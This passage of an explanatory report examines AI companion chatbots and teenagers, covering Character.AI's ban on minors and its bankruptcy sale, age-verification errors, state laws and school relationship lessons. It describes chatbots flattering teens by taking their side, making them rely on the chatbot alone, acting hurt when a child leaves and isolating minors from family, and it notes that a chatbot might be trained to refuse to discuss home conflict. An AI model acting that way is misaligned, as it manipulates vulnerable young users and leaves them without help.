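A chatbot can send teenagers back to people only if they have someone to turn to. In a British survey by Internet Matters, which Gill cites, a quarter of vulnerable children who used chatbots said they did so because they had no one else to talk to, compared with 9% of all the children. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), an AI companion user who was afraid of losing her boyfriend said that confiding in an AI made her sad because she felt she had nobody else. A cheerful suggestion to phone a friend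 could make someone like her feel worse.

A chatbot can put some teenagers in danger by suggesting the obvious person to talk to. If it tells a gay 15-year-old to talk to his parents, they may throw him out of the house, and if it sends a girl to her stepfather, he may be the man who is hurting her. The chatbot should ask who has been safe to talk to before, and suggest someone outside the home if the answer is nobody. That could be a school counsellor, but American schools had 376 students per counsellor in 2023–24, according to Gill, more than the recommended 250.

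Radesky and colleagues advise doctors to help teenagers who seek AI companionship find offline activities that match their interests. A chatbot could similarly suggest that a lonely teenager try a place to meet people, such as a chess club, instead of suggesting a person to call. Friendships take months to form, though, and until then the teenager may have little company except the chatbot. If it ends every conversation by suggesting they talk to friends they don't have, the teenager will probably switch to an app that doesn't.

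The boy can call his girlfriend, but the chatbot can't be sure that this is wise. If he replies that she goes through his phone and he is afraid of her, "call her tonight" was bad advice, and the chatbot should take it back and help him reach someone else.

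## What have companies, lawmakers and schools done?

Arizona State University's warning recommends better chatbots, relationship education and counselling. It doesn't recommend keeping teenagers off AI, which is what the best-known company measure and several proposed laws would do. The laws that American states have passed mostly require companies to tell users that they are talking to a machine and to respond properly when someone mentions suicide.

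### Character.AI shuts minors out of its chats

In October 2025 Character.AI, which was facing several lawsuits over harm to children, announced that it would end "open-ended" chats between its characters and users under 18. These chats were the part of the app that could stand in for a friend. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) reported that the change would take effect by 25 November. SiliconANGLE (2025) wrote that about 10% of the app's 20 million users would leave as a result, but teenagers could keep their accounts and use other features.

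The company explained that regulators had asked how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". That concern is unusually close to the Arizona State argument, because a content filter does not stop a chatbot from replacing a difficult talk with a girlfriend.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), and put its app up for auction. The buyer would get users' chat histories, and 42 state attorneys general tried to stop the sale, as Hong (2026) reported in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*. On 2 December, the company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition had won with a bid of over $32 million. The winning bidder plans to keep the app running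 but will receive no accounts or data belonging to users under 18. As of 5 December, the sale still needed approval from the bankruptcy court, which had scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

Leaving minors' accounts out of the sale protects their privacy, but the new owner could still decide to let teenagers chat again. The announcement includes only a general commitment to the existing safety standards. If a 15-year-old signed up as a 20-year-old, the company may also have them recorded as an adult, and their account and chats would then go to the buyer.

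*Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the attorneys general put the number of minors' accounts at 2.1 million, out of more than 21 million in the United States. The closure never required teenagers to delete their accounts, so this number isn't evidence that it failed. No known study has followed the teenagers who lost their chats to see whether they turned to friends, to another app or to nobody.

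### How often do age checks fail?

Other companies restrict minors without shutting them out. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), describes several of these restrictions. OpenAI uses a model to estimate from people's behaviour whether they are under 18, and gives those users a restricted version of ChatGPT. Google lets children under 13 use its chatbot only through a parent-controlled account, and has rules to stop the chatbot from acting as a companion to minors or expressing needs of its own. Meta lets parents turn off chats with AI characters.

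Most of these measures work only if the company knows how old the user is. The teenagers who advised the Arizona State team called age verification ineffective, and JCOTS agrees that people can get round many age checks. How often they do so on chatbots is unknown. The best evidence is about the weakest kind of check, asking social media users to enter their date of birth. In 2022 the British regulator Ofcom found that about a third of children aged 8 to 17 with a social media profile were registered as 18 or over.

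Checking identity documents or estimating age from behaviour should catch more of these children, but estimating age also mistakes some adults for minors. Suppose an app has 20 million users and a tenth of them are minors, which were roughly Character.AI's numbers. To use invented error rates, suppose also that its system recognises 90% of the minors and mistakes 5% of the adults for minors. It would correctly restrict 1.8 million minors and miss 200,000. It would also restrict 900,000 adults, a third of everyone restricted. Requiring stronger evidence before restricting a user would spare more adults but let more minors through.

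Adults who are wrongly restricted may have to prove their age with a document, which gives the company more personal data. When Character.AI announced its age limit, its plans for verifying ages were among the first things people questioned, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025), but child safety advocates praised the decision.

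The wording of the law can also discourage companies from checking users' ages. California's extra protections for minors apply only when a company actually knows that a user is a minor, so a company that never asks has fewer duties. Oregon's law, which takes effect in January 2027, also covers users whom a company "has reason to believe" are minors. In *The Rest of the West*, which compares the two laws with Washington's, the Future of Privacy Forum expects Oregon's wording to make companies act on hints about a user's age.

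### Should anyone under 18 use an AI companion?

Common Sense Media thinks minors should not use AI companions. In its review of Character.AI, it warns that the app could confuse young people about what is real and lead to attachments that interfere with human relationships. It accepts that such an app may ease loneliness, but considers the evidence weak. Some members of Congress support the GUARD Act, a Senate bill that would prohibit minors from using AI companions and require companies to verify the age of every account holder.

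Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the Washington think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, argues that lawmakers are copying ideas that already failed with social media, such as age verification and blanket bans, and could cut children off from tools that help them. Ambrose prefers parental controls, more transparency from companies and safeguards against documented harms. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, doesn't trust lawmakers to design parental controls, and Mullin (2026), in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, opposes a federal bill for that reason.

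Opponents of a ban can also cite Common Sense Media's own survey. JCOTS notes that nearly 40% of the teenagers who had used AI companions said they had applied social skills they practised with the AI in their relationships with people. This is self-reported, and some of them would have learned the same skills anyway, but a ban would remove the chance to practise as well as the risks.

The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because they are often talking about different products. A ban on AI companions would still let a gay 15-year-old who has told nobody ask ChatGPT how to come out. The objection that some teenagers have no alternative is much stronger against a ban on all chatbots, but Common Sense Media's recommendation covers only companions.

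Some evidence supports treating companions more strictly. JCOTS describes a 2025 study in which researchers posed as adolescents in a health crisis, such as thinking about suicide, and tested 10 general-purpose chatbots and 15 companions. The general-purpose chatbots gave a referral to a specific source of help in 73.3% of cases, compared with 11.1% for the companions. JCOTS still concludes that policy shouldn't distinguish between the two, because they share the same technology and many of the same design features. That conclusion seems right for flattery, but the crisis results suggest that the makers of general-purpose chatbots had put more work into safety.

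Banning only companion chatbots would hardly affect the behaviour Ha describes. In the Pew figures that JCOTS cites, 59% of American teenagers used ChatGPT and 9% used Character.AI. A boy who wants a chatbot to tell him that he won the argument doesn't need a companion app. A ban might still be worthwhile for teenagers who get drawn into sexual role-play or are in danger, but concern about relationship skills adds little to the case for it.

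### What the laws require chatbots to do

States have passed laws quickly. JCOTS counted 16 states with chatbot legislation by the end of July 2026, and Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists nearly 126 bills in 37 states. New York was first, passing a law on AI companions as part of its 2025 budget. Companies there must make "reasonable efforts" to detect and respond to users' suicidal thoughts. They must also remind users every three hours that they are talking to AI, according to MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026).

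California's SB 243 has been in force since 1 January 2026, and other states have used it as a model. A company must disclose that its companion chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. It must also have a procedure to keep the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm and to refer users who mention either to a crisis service. California Legislature's *CA SB243* requires the company to publish that procedure on its website. At least every three hours, the company must remind users it knows are minors to take a break. It must also take steps to keep the chatbot from showing them sexually explicit images, and warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. Every year, it must report its crisis referrals to the state. People harmed by a violation can sue for $1,000 per violation.

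Hardly any teenager will see the three-hour notice. In Aura's device records, only one child averaged nearly three hours a day on generative AI. The notice may help a few very heavy users, but like a time limit, it doesn't affect a teenager who asks a chatbot one quick question about a friend.

An earlier version of the law would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop a companion chatbot from "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates", according to a California State Assembly analysis. The final law doesn't address engagement. JCOTS reports that many of the advocacy groups backing the bill withdrew their support after lawmakers made changes requested by industry representatives, including exemptions for smart speakers and video games.

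California added to these rules on 10 September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the law sets time limits for minors and requires built-in mental health resources and safety plans. If a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, the company must alert the child's parents. OpenAI supported the law, which is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025.

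Telling parents could save a child's life, but it may also lead some teenagers to keep quiet, since most of the young people in RAND's survey who had asked a chatbot for help with bad feelings had told nobody about it. An alert could also make things worse for a child whose parents are the source of the danger. Lawmakers had to weigh these risks against the cases where a parent didn't know anything was wrong.

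### Does any law deal with flattery or displacement?

Washington's HB 2225 comes closest to addressing the university's concern. It and Oregon's SB 1546 both take effect on 1 January 2027. Like the laws in California and New York, they require a procedure for responding to users who mention suicide or self-harm, but they also regulate how chatbots behave towards minors in other conversations.

| Law | In force | Regular reminders | Flattery | Replacing other people |
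|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law | Since 2025 | Every three hours | No rule | No rule |
| California's SB 243 | Since January 2026 | Every three hours for minors | No rule | No rule |
| Oregon's SB 1546 | From January 2027 | Every three hours for minors | No direct rule | Chatbots may not simulate emotional dependence with minors |
| Washington's HB 2225 | From January 2027 | Every hour for minors | Limits on excessive praise of minors | Limits on replies designed to isolate minors from family or friends |

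Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), the version of the bill that the state's House of Representatives passed, requires companies to take reasonable measures to prevent "manipulative engagement techniques." These include "excessive praise designed to foster emotional attachment or prolong use," replies designed to make a minor rely on the chatbot alone for emotional support, and chatbots acting hurt or lonely when a child wants to leave. The law firm Hunton lists the limits on praise and isolation among the provisions of the law as enacted.

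These rules fit the two risks in Arizona State's warning better than anything in the other three states, but they would still miss the ordinary case. If a chatbot told the boy who skipped his girlfriend's football match that her anger was unreasonable, the reply would probably be legal, because it doesn't praise him or tell him to avoid her, and nobody designed it to make him more attached to the chatbot. But it might leave him less willing to apologise. A rule against such replies would be hard to write, because the chatbot is sometimes right to take the user's side and a regulator can't tell from one person's account when it is.

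Displacement is even harder to legislate against. None of the four laws requires a chatbot to refer users to a person except in a crisis.

A rule against isolating teenagers can also backfire. Washington's list of prohibited practices includes encouraging minors to withhold information from parents or other trusted adults. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that this ban may be hard to apply where there is conflict or abuse at home. A cautious company might train its chatbot to recommend telling parents even when that is unsafe, or to refuse to discuss the matter.

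Some proposals address flattery more directly. A Virginia bill that lawmakers sent to JCOTS for study would have kept minors away from companions capable of "prioritizing mirroring over user safety". JCOTS recommends limiting sycophancy by default in every chatbot, for adults as well as minors. The limit wouldn't depend on age checks, because a 15-year-old who claims to be 20 would still get the less flattering version. The proposal needs a way to measure sycophancy, and published tests give different estimates of how much of it there is.

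The Arizona State article seems to have reached these lawmakers. JCOTS's report summarises a "2026 qualitative study" that warns of "relational displacement" and "maladaptive relational learning", and it describes the teenagers on the study's advisory board as Hispanic/Latino high school students. Like some of the press coverage, this description makes the article sound more like a research finding than an argument. But JCOTS tells lawmakers that evidence about minors is limited and doesn't generalise to the whole population. It bases its case for legislation mainly on extreme harms such as suicide.

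The laws' effect will depend largely on which products they cover. California and Washington define chatbots by what they can do, so their laws may include general-purpose chatbots that can keep up a relationship over many conversations. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies have been lobbying for rules that exempt some of their main products. Exempting general-purpose chatbots would leave out the ones that most teenagers use.

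### Congress and the Federal Trade Commission

Congress had passed no chatbot law by August 2026, and no later one is known. The House of Representatives has approved the KIDS Act, a package of online safety measures that would require chatbots to disclose that they aren't human, give minors crisis resources and remind them to take a break after three hours. A Senate committee advanced four proposals of its own in August. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that several senators had called the House package "toothless". Any bill that hasn't passed both chambers when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

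Two of the other bills are closer to what the Arizona State team wants. The sponsors of the SAFE KIDS Act, introduced in June, were worried about children relying on chatbots for emotional support and companionship, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). The SAFE BOTs Act would have the government run a four-year longitudinal study of how chatbots affect minors' mental health, which would answer the team's call for research. It would also block states from passing laws on the same matters. A separate Senate draft from September would override state AI laws more broadly, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Depending on the final wording, Washington State's limits on praise and isolation could be overridden soon after they take effect.

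The Federal Trade Commission, which protects American consumers, opened an inquiry in September 2025. It ordered OpenAI, Google's parent company Alphabet, Character.AI, Meta, Snap and others to explain how they test the safety of chatbots that act as companions and how they limit harm to children and teenagers. The inquiry could produce better evidence than another survey because the companies hold information that outside researchers lack, including complete conversations and records of how long young people use the chatbots. As far as is known, the commission has not published any findings.

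### What schools can teach

The other half of Arizona State's request was for lessons in schools. Some governments already require such lessons. Secondary schools in England, for example, have had to teach relationships and sex education since 2020. Researchers have tested the effectiveness of such lessons far more thoroughly than anything about chatbots.

In one of the best trials, David Wolfe and colleagues randomly assigned 20 schools in Ontario, Canada, with 1,722 students aged 14 and 15, either to teach a course called the Fourth R or to continue their usual health classes. The course's 21 lessons took 28 hours in all, and students practised relationship skills as well as hearing about them. Two and a half years later, 7.4% of those who had taken the course reported having been physically violent towards a dating partner in the past year, compared with 9.8% of the others. Training and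 materials cost about 16 Canadian dollars per student.

Nearly all of the benefit was among boys, of whom 2.7% reported violence after the course, compared with 7.1% without it. Among girls the figures were 11.9% and 12.1%. The result for boys is relevant to Ha's example of a boy who wants to control whom his girlfriend talks to, but the trial measured physical violence, not control. The overall result, published in 2009, only just reached statistical significance, and its size depends on the analysis. The raw percentages give an odds ratio of about 1.36, while the researchers' adjusted estimate was 2.42, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.00 to 6.02. The students also reported their own behaviour, and some boys may have learned from the course to keep quiet about violence.

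Two and a half years is a long time for a school course's effects to remain measurable. Studies of other programmes suggest that some of the benefit fades. In 2011 Joseph Durlak and colleagues combined 213 studies of school programmes that teach social and emotional skills, covering about 270,000 children from kindergarten to high school. Just after the programmes, participants scored 0.57 standard deviations higher on these skills than other children. In the few studies that measured skills again at least six months later, the advantage was 0.26. Those studies may have differed from the rest, so the comparison doesn't reliably show how fast the skills fade, but some benefit seems to last.

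Neither piece of research shows whether relationship lessons would change how teenagers use chatbots. Less dating violence would make the lessons worthwhile even if chatbot use didn't change. A school that already teaches a course like the Fourth R could easily look for an effect by adding one lesson in which students describe the same quarrel to a chatbot from each side, compare the two replies and then discuss the quarrel with each other.

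Schools also have some control over the chatbots, because some students discuss personal matters with AI on school devices or software. A school can ask a supplier how its chatbot responds when a student describes an argument with a friend, and can add a real counsellor's name to the reply.

The counsellor also needs time to see the student. American counsellors have an average of 376 students each, so a counsellor who could keep 20 hours a week free for individual conversations would have about three minutes a week for each student.
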